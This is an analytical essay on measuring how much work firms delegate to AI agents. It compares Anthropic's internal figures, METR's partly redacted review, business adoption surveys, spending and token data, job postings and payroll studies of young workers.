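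The study compared code by agents and by people, matching on author, month and part of the codebase, and found no difference in how often someone later deleted or reverted the code. This is a useful check for sloppy work, but engineers may give agents the easier changes, and the measure can't identify code that works but that nobody needed. Anthropic concedes that more code doesn't mean better code or better business results, according to IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构* (2026).

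The share of code written by AI is an even weaker guide to how much work people have handed over to it. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports one such share. Suppose a team of engineers keeps writing 1,000 lines a week by hand, and agents add 4,000 lines of new tools and experiments. The AI share is then 80%, even though the engineers have handed over none of their own work. If the agents added 9,000 lines, the share would be 90%.

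METR researcher Thomas Kwa has tried to estimate how much useful research such numbers represent. He argues that code volume can grow far more than research output, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. A comment on his post gives the example of researchers who spend half their time coding and half on everything else, and whose progress needs both in fixed proportion. If coding became instantaneous, they could at most double their other work, so they would have use for only twice as much code.

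Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in code. Under those assumptions, the research could use at most a quarter of the new total. Real research is more flexible, because when code takes little effort to produce, people can replace some careful thought with trying everything, and a tool that was never worth building may now be worth a little. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure overstates the gain, according to the website tokenfeed. A survey of 130 employees produced an estimate of fourfold, and the company believes the true gain is somewhat lower.

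### Fewer juniors, or a smaller share of them

Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the share of juniors fell from 27% to 9% among Anthropic's new technical hires and from 21% to 14% among its technical staff. The share hardly changed in other departments, which is some evidence that coding agents caused the decline. A staff survey from April 2026 also gives this explanation some support, as about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said that AI had led them to hire fewer people.

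These are shares of a company that was growing very fast. Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of employees. If a company of 1,000 people tripled in size with those proportions, its junior technical staff would grow from about 128 to 235. Anthropic could therefore have employed over 80% more junior engineers and researchers while their share shrank by a third.

The share could also be falling for other reasons. A company that has become rich and famous can attract experienced people who would have turned it down two years earlier, and it may prefer them. Judging by the managers' answers, AI is probably part of the cause, but most of them didn't report hiring fewer people because of it.

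### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a more direct measure, which sorts the company's AI research and development into six levels of automation by how much of the work AI does. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the work under human supervision in August, up from less than 1% in February. It classed none of the work as fully autonomous.

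Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. They might overstate Claude's role, or mistake a long transcript full of agent activity for work Claude led when a person had made the decisions that mattered. If they wrongly counted a tenth of the work Claude didn't lead, and missed none that it did, the true share in August would be about 18%. A constant error can't explain most of the increase, because the models put the share below 1% in February and so can't have been wrongly counting 10% of all work then. But the error could have grown, because by August there was presumably much more work in which it was hard to tell whether Claude was helping or leading.

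An earlier staff survey, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), had different results. In August 2025, 132 engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work.

| Figure | Share of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% for most staff, August 2025 | A respondent's own work | Work the respondent could "fully delegate" |
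| 80%, reported in June 2026 | Anthropic's code | Code that Claude wrote, whoever directed it |
| 26%, August 2026 | AI research and development | Work that Claude led under supervision |

The figures in the table can't be read as a trend. Anthropic staff were already fully delegating some of their work in August 2025, but six months later the company's raters found that Claude led less than 1% of research. This is probably because someone can fully delegate a small bug fix and still lead the project it belongs to. Some respondents also took "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all, while others took it to mean light checking.

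About half of the survey's respondents answered a post on Slack, which probably attracted people with strong opinions, and answers weren't anonymous. The survey is still useful for showing how people chose what to delegate. They delegated work that was boring, self-contained or easy to check, and kept design and high-level planning for themselves. One engineer didn't use Claude for anything that would take under ten minutes. One complaint was that Claude starts without an engineer's background knowledge of the team's code, so doing the job by hand could be easier than perfecting the prompt.

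Staff also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened otherwise. Since they did 59% of their work with Claude, about 16% of all their work would be new. Some of it was valuable and some was, in their words, "nice-to-have". This new work raises the measured amount of delegated work without replacing any work that people were already doing.

### An outside check, partly blacked out

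Companies choose which of these numbers to publish, so it matters whether outsiders can examine the data behind them. METR did so for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

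METR examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which tests whether the agents' hours and code are producing better models. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one ($1 + 0.8 \times 0.9$), while commits per engineer rose fivefold.

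That comparison is rough because faster research may run into limits on computing power and later improvements may be harder to find. Still, it suggests that agents were doing real research work and that code volume exaggerates how much they did. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

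Readers can check little of this evidence. According to a notice at the start of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence could support several interpretations.

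The access still revealed information that Anthropic had not published. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of that report, which gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the speedup had already passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of the time were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

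METR had also disagreed with Anthropic in May, when it reviewed an earlier risk report. It gave little weight to the company's survey of how staff used its model because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys (METR, 2026). METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though they do give it access and free tokens (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), and a company unhappy with one review could refuse the next.

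### Whether ordinary firms will follow

There is some evidence that changes in how Anthropic's staff work later appear at other companies. In the 2025 survey, Anthropic's engineers described starting with simple requests and trusting Claude with more over time. The customer records discussed in the previous section later showed experienced users approving fewer steps. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring, much as at Anthropic. However, these companies had all chosen to buy Claude, and they often got the most value where they had reorganised jobs around it, which may take an established firm years.

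AI companies also differ from their customers in what they pay to run agents, though this difference may be temporary. Tunguz puts the cost of running models for an OpenAI researcher at up to $2.5 million a year. An AI company pays what its own computers cost to run, while a customer would pay the retail price, and few employers would spend that much on one person's agents. If prices keep falling, the price difference affects $L$ more than $k$.

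The kind of work may matter for longer. Engineers can test within minutes whether an agent's code works, but it may take years and a court case to find out that a contract was badly drafted. Anthropic's staff also know the models unusually well and can ask the people who built them for help.

Anthropic also has a product to sell, and it published the workforce study shortly before an expected stock-market listing. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned its motives for that reason. The incentive could have influenced which numbers became key findings, though it doesn't make them false. In 2025 the company wrote that its results "likely don't generalize to other organizations", but by October 2026 it was presenting itself as a possible leading indicator.

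Anthropic's less technical departments may be the best guide for other firms. An accountant there does roughly what accountants do elsewhere, though with more encouragement to use Claude. Marketing staff, with 12 hours' worth of agent text a week compared with 424 for engineers, are probably closer to typical office workers. Their use is far below the headline figure of six agent hours for every human hour.

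Even then, a single comparison can't show whether a company is just behind Anthropic or will level off at a lower share of agent-led work. Suppose agents led 1% of the work at an insurance company in August 2026. The insurer might be about six months behind Anthropic, which was near that level in February, or its share might level off at 3% because most of its work is hard to check. Only repeated measurements at the insurer could show which was right.

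## Business surveys, spending and token counts

Official surveys cover ordinary firms, which AI companies' figures on their own staff leave out. Most of these surveys record only whether a firm uses AI at all, and the published share of firms that do ranges from 20% to 89% across official and private surveys. Payment records and token counts measure how much AI a firm buys, which is closer to how much work it hands over to AI. But both measures can change a lot while the amount of work stays the same.

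### Why adoption rates run from 20% to 89%

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses, and about 20,000 reply. The bureau asks whether they used AI in any of their functions in the last two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that reproduces the Census figures, puts the share at 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, up from 17.3% a year earlier. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that 10% to 11% of respondents in late 2025 said they didn't know. If that share hasn't changed, leaving those firms out would raise the latest rate to about 28%.

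Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asks firms with at least ten employees whether they use any of eight listed technologies, such as speech recognition and natural language generation, for any purpose. In 2025, 20% of firms did.

The AI index from Ramp, which provides company cards and bill payment, counts a business as an adopter in a given month if it paid for an AI product that month. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026), puts the share of adopters at 56.8% for October 2026. The index covers more than 85,000 American businesses, but they are all Ramp customers, among whom start-ups and technology firms are overrepresented. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) adds that the index misses free tools and AI features built into other software.

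The highest figure comes from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), in which 89% of respondents work at organisations that regularly use AI in at least one function. The 1,719 respondents come from 97 countries, and McKinsey weights their answers by each country's contribution to world output (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). More than a third work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, so the survey hardly represents the typical firm.

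| Source | Population | What counts | Weighting | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | US businesses with employees | AI in any function in the last two weeks | By firm | 25.0%, to 1 November 2026 |
| Eurostat | EU firms with 10 or more employees | Any of eight AI technologies | By firm | 20%, 2025 |
| Ramp | Ramp's US business customers | A payment for AI that month | By firm | 56.8%, October 2026 |
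| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents worldwide | Regular AI use in at least one function | By country's output | 89%, May–June 2026 |

Weighting matters because large firms are rare but employ most people. The table below combines Allen's figures on American firms with Census adoption rates. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Willison (2026) averaged these rates over the six surveys up to early October 2026. The rate for firms with fewer than 50 employees is approximate.

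| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 95% | 26.6% | About 23% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Weighting each adoption rate by the share of firms gives an overall rate of 23%, while weighting the same answers by the share of jobs gives 34%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026), which uses a special Census supplement from the previous winter, gives similar figures of 18% by firm and 32% by employment.

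Even so, an Atlanta Fed survey of American executives found that firms using AI employed 78% of the workforce in November 2025, so weighting can't fully explain the difference. Allen suggests that the Census question still makes people think of substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to say their firms use AI. Large firms also easily count as AI users, since one team using a chatbot can be enough for a "yes".

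A firm that says it uses AI may use it very little. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of the firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

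### What a change of wording did

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms about AI used "in producing goods or services". According to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), this wording was meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. It also excluded marketing, accounting and much of the other office work where firms use AI. The new wording, "in any of its business functions", raised the reported rate of AI use from about 10% to 17% almost immediately.

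The effect also differed by industry. Allen found that the rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, where a firm might use AI for its accounts but not on the production line. Comparing industries under the old question would therefore have made manufacturers look further behind than they were.

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) had estimated how many AI-using firms the old question missed. Among European firms, use for any purpose was on average five times as common as use in production. Applying the European relationship to the US Census rate of about 7% in early 2025 gave an estimate that 34% of American firms used AI for any purpose. Under the reworded question, only half as many firms reported using it. One likely reason is that Eurostat's list of technologies reminds people of software they wouldn't otherwise think of as AI.

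The new question is better for measuring adoption, but I'm not sure it is better for measuring delegation, because a firm where someone drafts an email with a chatbot now counts the same as one where an agent handles the invoices. The change also broke the continuity of the trend data. A Census economist opposed it for that reason, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*.

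In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data that appeared to show AI use falling at large companies. In a version of the chart that Willison made at the time, the rate for firms with 250 or more employees fell from around 14% to 12%. The Census Bureau changed the question two months later, so the old series can't show whether this was noise or a real pause. Under the new wording, the rate for these firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October, so any decline did not last.

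The Census Bureau reworded the question again in October 2026, after an executive order. The survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" and gives new examples. The overall rate went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many people. The rate among health care and social assistance businesses fell from 27.6% to 24.6%, but the rate for that smaller group had changed by three points between surveys before.

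### Surveys that ask about agents

The Census question doesn't separate agents from other AI. Its list of examples has included "virtual agents" since 2023, but that phrase usually means a customer-service chatbot, and the list also includes voice recognition. The survey of American workers in Allen's note covers generative AI, which 41% used for work in late 2025 and 12% used daily. The survey can't show whether workers used it to carry out a task or to answer a question.

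McKinsey asks about agents separately, defining them as systems that can plan a multi-step job and carry it out by themselves. In the 2026 survey, 40% of respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share was 22%, almost unchanged from the previous year. Only about two in ten of all respondents reported scaling agents across the whole organisation.

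These answers depend on what vendors call their products. In *Gartner Predicts Over 40% of Agentic AI Projects Will Be Canceled by End of 2027* (2025), the research firm Gartner described "agent washing", or selling existing chatbots, assistants and automation software as agents. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents had real ones. If a supplier starts calling its chatbot an agent, a manager may honestly repeat that label in a survey, and the firm's answer could change from "no agents" to "scaling agents" without any change in who does the work.

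McKinsey's definition should exclude some relabelled products, but only if the respondent knows how the product works. The flat result for smaller organisations is some evidence that relabelling didn't cause the whole rise, since they buy many of the same products as large firms. However, large firms may buy more from the suppliers that relabel. Respondents would find it harder to answer with a product name if they were asked about the last task an agent finished without help.

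### What spending measures

Spending on AI gives more weight to a firm that runs agents all day than to one that pays for a single chatbot account. The link with delegated work has three parts:

$$S = p \times k \times W$$

where $S$ is spending on tokens, $p$ is the average price of a token, $k$ is the number of tokens used for each unit of work and $W$ is the amount of work. Spending tracks work only while $p$ and $k$ hold still, and neither has.

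*The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Ramp's index of token prices had fallen 48% from its February peak. Another index, from Silicon Data, had fallen 54% since May. In August and September, Ramp's customers used more tokens while their spending on them stayed flat. The average price then fell another 21% in about a month, as Kharazian reports, and spending on tokens from OpenAI grew by 2.1% and from Anthropic by 0.5%. With spending up about 1%, businesses must have bought roughly 28% more tokens ($1.01/0.79 \approx 1.28$).

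Providers' revenue has the same problem. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, reports that the company's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, but that the increase was $1.44 billion smaller than the previous quarter's. Part of that slowdown may reflect lower prices rather than weaker demand. Claude Opus 5.5 had cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, so a customer that switched would need to give it 67% more work for its bill to stay the same. SaaStr cites an estimate that price cuts reduced the quarter's revenue by about $600 million, which would explain a bit over 40% of the slowdown.

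The average price per token can fall even when providers don't cut their prices. Agents reread the same material many times, and providers charge much less for text they have cached, or saved from an earlier request. Suppose new text costs $5 per million tokens and cached text costs $0.50. A chatbot job that uses a million new tokens costs $5. An agent job that uses two million new tokens and eight million cached ones costs $14, or $1.40 per million. The average price is 72% lower because most of the agent's tokens are cached, but the customer pays almost three times as much.

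Firms can also pay for AI without delegating work to it. A firm may pay to test an agent on last year's invoices, which a clerk has already processed, or pay for subscriptions that staff rarely open. Free trials produce work but no revenue. The Information reported that the share of Ramp customers paying for AI fell from 42.5% in May to 42% in June because companies were cancelling chatbot subscriptions, while their spending on models through APIs kept rising. The rise in API spending was probably more important for delegation, but the headline adoption rate fell.

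Resale causes double counting. If a law firm pays $100 to a legal-software company, which pays Anthropic $60 of it for tokens, the two suppliers together report $160 of revenue from $100 of customer spending. Resale also makes provider revenue depend on investors. *AI交易裂缝扩大*, 许's Chinese account of Ramp's data, traces money from the investment firm Coatue to the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which spent money on Claude tokens. Anthropic recorded that spending as revenue, and Coatue also owned shares in Anthropic. The agents may have done real work for Cursor's users, but some of that use could disappear if investors stopped subsidising it.

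In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, those businesses spent a median of about $10,200 per employee, while the median firm spent $16.32. Total spending therefore mainly reflects a few hundred technology and finance companies, and the median better indicates whether ordinary firms have started to delegate much work to AI.

### More tokens for the same work

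A token is often a short word or part of a longer one. Token counts avoid the problem of falling prices, but they still depend on $k$.

An agent usually works in steps, and in a simple set-up the model rereads everything so far at each step. If each of $n$ steps adds $m$ tokens, the total it processes is

$$m + 2m + \dots + nm = \frac{m\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

With 10 steps of 1,000 tokens each, that comes to 55,000 tokens. With 20 steps it comes to 210,000, so doubling the number of steps almost quadruples the count. The table shows what happens when the same agent fixes the same bug with longer reasoning, and then fails twice before succeeding.

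| How the agent fixes the bug | Tokens processed | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps of 1,000 tokens, works first time | 55,000 | 1 |
| Ten steps of 2,000 tokens, works first time | 110,000 | 1 |
| Ten steps of 2,000 tokens, works on the third attempt | 330,000 | 1 |

The last row has six times as many tokens as the first but no more finished work. Token counts can also fall as models improve. If a new model no longer makes the two failed attempts, its token count falls by two thirds, even though people have more reason to delegate work to it.

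许 cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that demand for tokens grew about 18-fold between December 2025 and late September 2026. Delegated work is unlikely to have grown that much. Longer runs and more reasoning per task probably account for much of the increase, although no public data set separates their effect from that of additional work.

### Staff who burned tokens to climb a ranking

Several employers made token counts less reliable by treating them as a sign of good work. At Meta, an employee built a ranking called "Claudeonomics" that covered about 85,000 staff. According to Fortune (2026), they used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is around 700 million each, while the top user averaged 281 billion, about 400 times as many. Fortune calculated that the top user's tokens could have cost over $1.4 million, though caching would have reduced the bill. The Decoder's *Meta employees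 compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* reports that the ranking awarded titles such as "Token Legend", and that some people left agents running for hours to raise their numbers.

Amazon also had a leaderboard for AI use, but closed it, saying it had served its purpose of encouraging people to try the tools. Employees told 404 Media that they had cheated to climb it, one of them after a manager complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough. Amazon had apparently told staff that token use wouldn't count in performance reviews, but Fortune reported in May 2026 that several employees worried that managers looked at it anyway. So employees can start inflating a number even when their employer attaches no formal reward to it.

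*The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, describes developers at Microsoft and Salesforce doing the same to meet usage targets. These reports all come from insiders, and nobody has measured what share of the tokens was wasted. The share could be small in most firms, but the companies involved are huge, and SaaStr notes that the kind of firms in Ramp's sample led the craze that spring.

Companies' budgets eventually limit this sort of inflation. Fortune reported in July that Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped employees' token spending. Spending per employee among Ramp's heaviest spenders also peaked in July and was lower in August and September. Kharazian attributes the slowdown mainly to lower prices. But if some of the spring's use was waste, part of the fall came from companies cutting that waste, and useful delegated work might not have fallen at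 all.

### Do agents work on Sundays?

Agents that run without supervision can keep working at weekends, so their spread should make token use more even across the week. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens and Kharazian (2026) tested this with Ramp's data and found that token use had become less even. Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions. They conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

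The result is good evidence against the idea that most business AI already runs around the clock. It is weaker evidence about supervision. Suppose a share $f$ of token use runs evenly through all seven days and the rest follows the card transactions:

$$\text{Sunday share} = \frac{f}{7} + 0.065\,(1-f)$$

A Sunday share of 9.8% then gives an $f$ of about 42%, and 6.3% gives slightly less than zero. The share of work done by round-the-clock agents can't have fallen from two fifths in late 2025 to nothing a few months later, as these figures imply. More likely, many early heavy users were start-up engineers who worked at weekends, and firms with ordinary office hours joined later.

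An unsupervised agent's activity can also follow the working week. An agent that answers customers' emails is busiest when customers write, and one that checks new code runs when programmers submit it. A fall in the weekend share of use also doesn't necessarily mean that agents did less weekend work. If total use had tripled over the period, Sunday use would have almost doubled despite its smaller share.

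### Traces on GitHub and consumer sign-ups

Public evidence of AI agent use is rare, but coding agents leave some. Many name themselves as co-author when they save a change, and others open proposals from a recognisable account or leave instruction files in the project. *Agentic Much? Adoption of Coding Agents on GitHub* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched for these traces in 129,134 projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. It estimated that 16% to 23% of the projects had used a coding agent, only months after most of these products came out.

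That figure is a share of projects, so a project with one agent-written change among 5,000 counts as much as one that agents wrote entirely. The search also misses private code, where most companies do their work, and any agent whose user has switched off the co-author line. If agents stopped adding that line by default, adoption would appear to collapse. The method also wouldn't work for most other jobs, because an agent that drafts a contract or books a trip leaves no public record.

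Consumer figures are weaker still. Meta's chief executive said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its Muse agent in a month and a half, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, October 2026). Setting up an account takes a few minutes, and Meta can advertise the agent to everyone who uses its apps. The 10 million is best read as an upper limit on how many people there could have delegated anything to Muse by then. A count of accounts that completed, say, five tasks in the latest month would be much more useful, because it would exclude people who tried the agent once and gave up.

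### Which of these series move first

The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, the only series here designed to be forward-looking. In the winter of 2025–26, Bonney and colleagues found that 22% expected to. The share actually using it was between 20.6% and 21.8% from mid-May to late July. TechInformed describes a study of earlier years that found adoption at first fell short of firms' expectations, then exceeded them, and matched them more closely by late 2025.

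This is a respectable record, but a simple extrapolation would have been nearly as accurate. The rate measured by the old question had grown by 68% in a year, or about 30% in six months, and the same growth from 18% gives 23%. Answers to the question also predict adoption rather than delegation, and a firm can adopt AI years before it delegates much to it.

Firms mostly pay for tokens as their agents run, so token spending rises and falls with use, while subscription spending can rise earlier if a company buys accounts for staff who haven't started using them. Spending by department may give the earliest sign that delegation is reaching new kinds of work. In Ramp's new breakdown, customer-service teams' share of classified spending rose from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October, while engineering still accounted for 72%. Support agents often deal with customers directly, so this spending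 is more likely than most to be for delegated work. However, the increase could come from a few very large buyers, given how concentrated the spending is.

Labels and sign-ups are the easiest figures to inflate, because a supplier can raise them with a new product name or a promotion. Token counts are the next easiest where staff believe managers are watching. Spending is harder to inflate for long because somebody has to approve the bill, and firms answering the Census survey have little to gain by exaggerating. For customer service, the number of requests that an agent closed and no person had to reopen is a better measure than any of these, and companies already have it in their own records.

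## Job postings and hiring

Job advertisements are public and quick to count, and they show which work employers still expect people to do, often months before anyone starts. A fall in advertisements could be an early sign that agents are taking over work, but employers also change their hiring for many other reasons, and the best-documented fall in hiring began before agents could do much.

### Two signals that move in opposite directions

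A firm that delegates work to agents may post more jobs for people to build and supervise them, and fewer for people to do the work itself. In software, the same job title can cover both. The Shift, an AI newsletter, reported in early 2026 that software engineering postings had risen 11% in a year, and attributed the increase to AI making software cheaper to build, which leads companies to build more of it. That may be right, but postings would also rise if employers needed engineers to check agents' code, or if they were hiring again after a slump.

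Job postings for agent-building skills can appear before a firm delegates work to agents, because someone has to connect an agent to the firm's records before it can do much. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that ten of the 58 American companies Anthropic interviewed about their use of Claude were hiring more because of AI, mainly to introduce the tools. A posting for agent-building skills shows only what a firm intends to do, and the project may fail.

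Many firms give work created by AI to existing staff without posting a job for it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that Danish employers absorbed AI chatbots by reorganising work, which included adding new tasks such as AI oversight. If an accountant starts spending Fridays checking an AI agent's invoices, the change won't appear in job postings.

### How an advertisement becomes a data point

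Data companies such as Lightcast and Revelio use software to collect job postings from job boards and employers' websites. The software removes duplicates, assigns each posting to an occupation and identifies the skills it mentions. The job site Indeed counts the postings on its own site.

Removing duplicate advertisements is difficult because a recruiter may reword the text or omit the employer's name. Suppose 100 vacancies each appear on three sites and the software catches 90% of the 200 copies. The database then shows 120 vacancies. If employers start using five sites and the software still catches 90% of copies, it shows 140, a rise of 17% with no increase in actual vacancies. A count of live advertisements also rises by half if the average advertisement runs for six weeks instead of four.

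"Ghost" advertisements are those that an employer has little intention of filling. A firm may want a list of candidates for later, or want to look as if it is growing. AI may make this worse, since writing an advertisement now takes almost no effort. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, cite research by Wiles and Horton on this effect as one reason to prefer payroll records to postings. Hires $H$ depend on both the number of postings $P$ and the share $f$ that employers fill:

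$$H = P \times f$$

If postings rise by 10% while the share of them that employers fill falls from 60% to 48%, hires fall by 12%. The same technology could therefore increase postings and reduce jobs.

Keyword searches introduce other errors. A search for "agent" also finds insurance and estate agents, and a search for "AI" finds receptionist jobs at companies that describe themselves as AI-driven. If a data company adds "agentic AI" to its list of skills, demand for that skill can seem to appear suddenly. Searches can also miss a real change. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly look for autonomy and judgement, but employers used those words in job advertisements long before AI agents existed.

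The US Bureau of Labor Statistics avoids some of these problems by asking employers directly. Its monthly survey of job openings counts a vacancy only if the work could start within 30 days and the employer is actively recruiting from outside the company. But the bureau publishes the results by industry, so they don't show whether openings at software companies are for programmers or receptionists.

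### Young workers on American payrolls

The most influential study of AI and hiring, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, uses payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. The study follows a fixed set of firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by exposure, defined as the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could make at least twice as fast.

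Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. Older workers have no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

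The gap comes from hiring. The rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, so layoffs can't explain the gap.

The headline figure has changed partly because the method has. The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported 13% after adjusting for shocks to individual firms. By the simpler comparison, the gap was already 15% in July 2025. It grew by about 0.47 percentage points a month over the first 32 months and by 0.36 a month over the next 11. The decline didn't speed up during those 11 months, even though agents improved enormously. In October 2025 the best agent could complete only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so most of the gap had opened before agents could do much paid work by themselves. Chatbots may have contributed, since an experienced worker with a chatbot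 might need less junior help.

Employment also responds slowly to hiring, which makes even the recent widening hard to interpret. Suppose employers permanently cut hiring of young people by a share $c$, and people leave the group at a rate $\delta$ a year by changing jobs or turning 26. After $t$ years the shortfall is

$$s(t) = c\,(1 - e^{-\delta t})$$

With a 20% cut and a $\delta$ of 0.5, the shortfall grows from 8% after one year to 13% after two and 16% after three, even though employers made the cut only once. A gap that widened until June 2026 doesn't necessarily mean that employers made new cuts that year.

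### How well the payroll result holds up

The main objection is that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT's release, as Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. The Stanford data partly support this. Early in the pandemic, young workers' employment in exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and then fell. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that this gain had disappeared by November 2022, which left exposed jobs roughly where they had been in 2018 and 2019. Relative employment then fell to about 17 points below that level. This further drop is a good answer to the claim that exposed jobs were only returning to normal after the pandemic, but it doesn't identify AI as the cause.

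They also checked whether other differences between occupations could explain the result. The table shows the change in employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, in percentage points.

| Difference between occupations taken into account | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
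| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Controlling for education changes the estimates most. It halves the estimate in one sample and cuts it by more than two thirds in the other, and neither estimate in the last row is statistically distinguishable from zero. If something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimates are better. But language models are good at what people learn from textbooks, so controlling for education may also remove part of the effect of AI. These data can't show which is the case, because the least exposed fifth contains no occupation where more than 35% of workers have a degree.

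The ADP sample may also overstate the national gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13 percentage points in the ADP data but by only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and that 2-point increase is not clearly different from zero. The two sources give similar figures for professional, information and financial services, at about 23 and 21 points. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration. ADP's clients tend to be large, and some of the missing junior jobs may have moved to small new firms outside the sample.

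Some evidence points to AI in particular. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where Claude users mostly hand over whole tasks, not in those where they mostly work through a task with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting employment. This evidence relies on Anthropic's automation and augmentation labels, which don't cover supervision. The decline was also sharpest in the states that use Claude most, but those states probably have more technology jobs too.

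### Two studies that found little overall

Humlum and Vestergaard could link AI use to individual workplaces, which the Stanford team couldn't do because ADP's firms are anonymous. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, at 7,000 Danish workplaces, in late 2023 and 2024, and matched the answers to official employment records. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, updated in 2026, compares changes over time between adopters and others, and rules out effects larger than 2% on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch.

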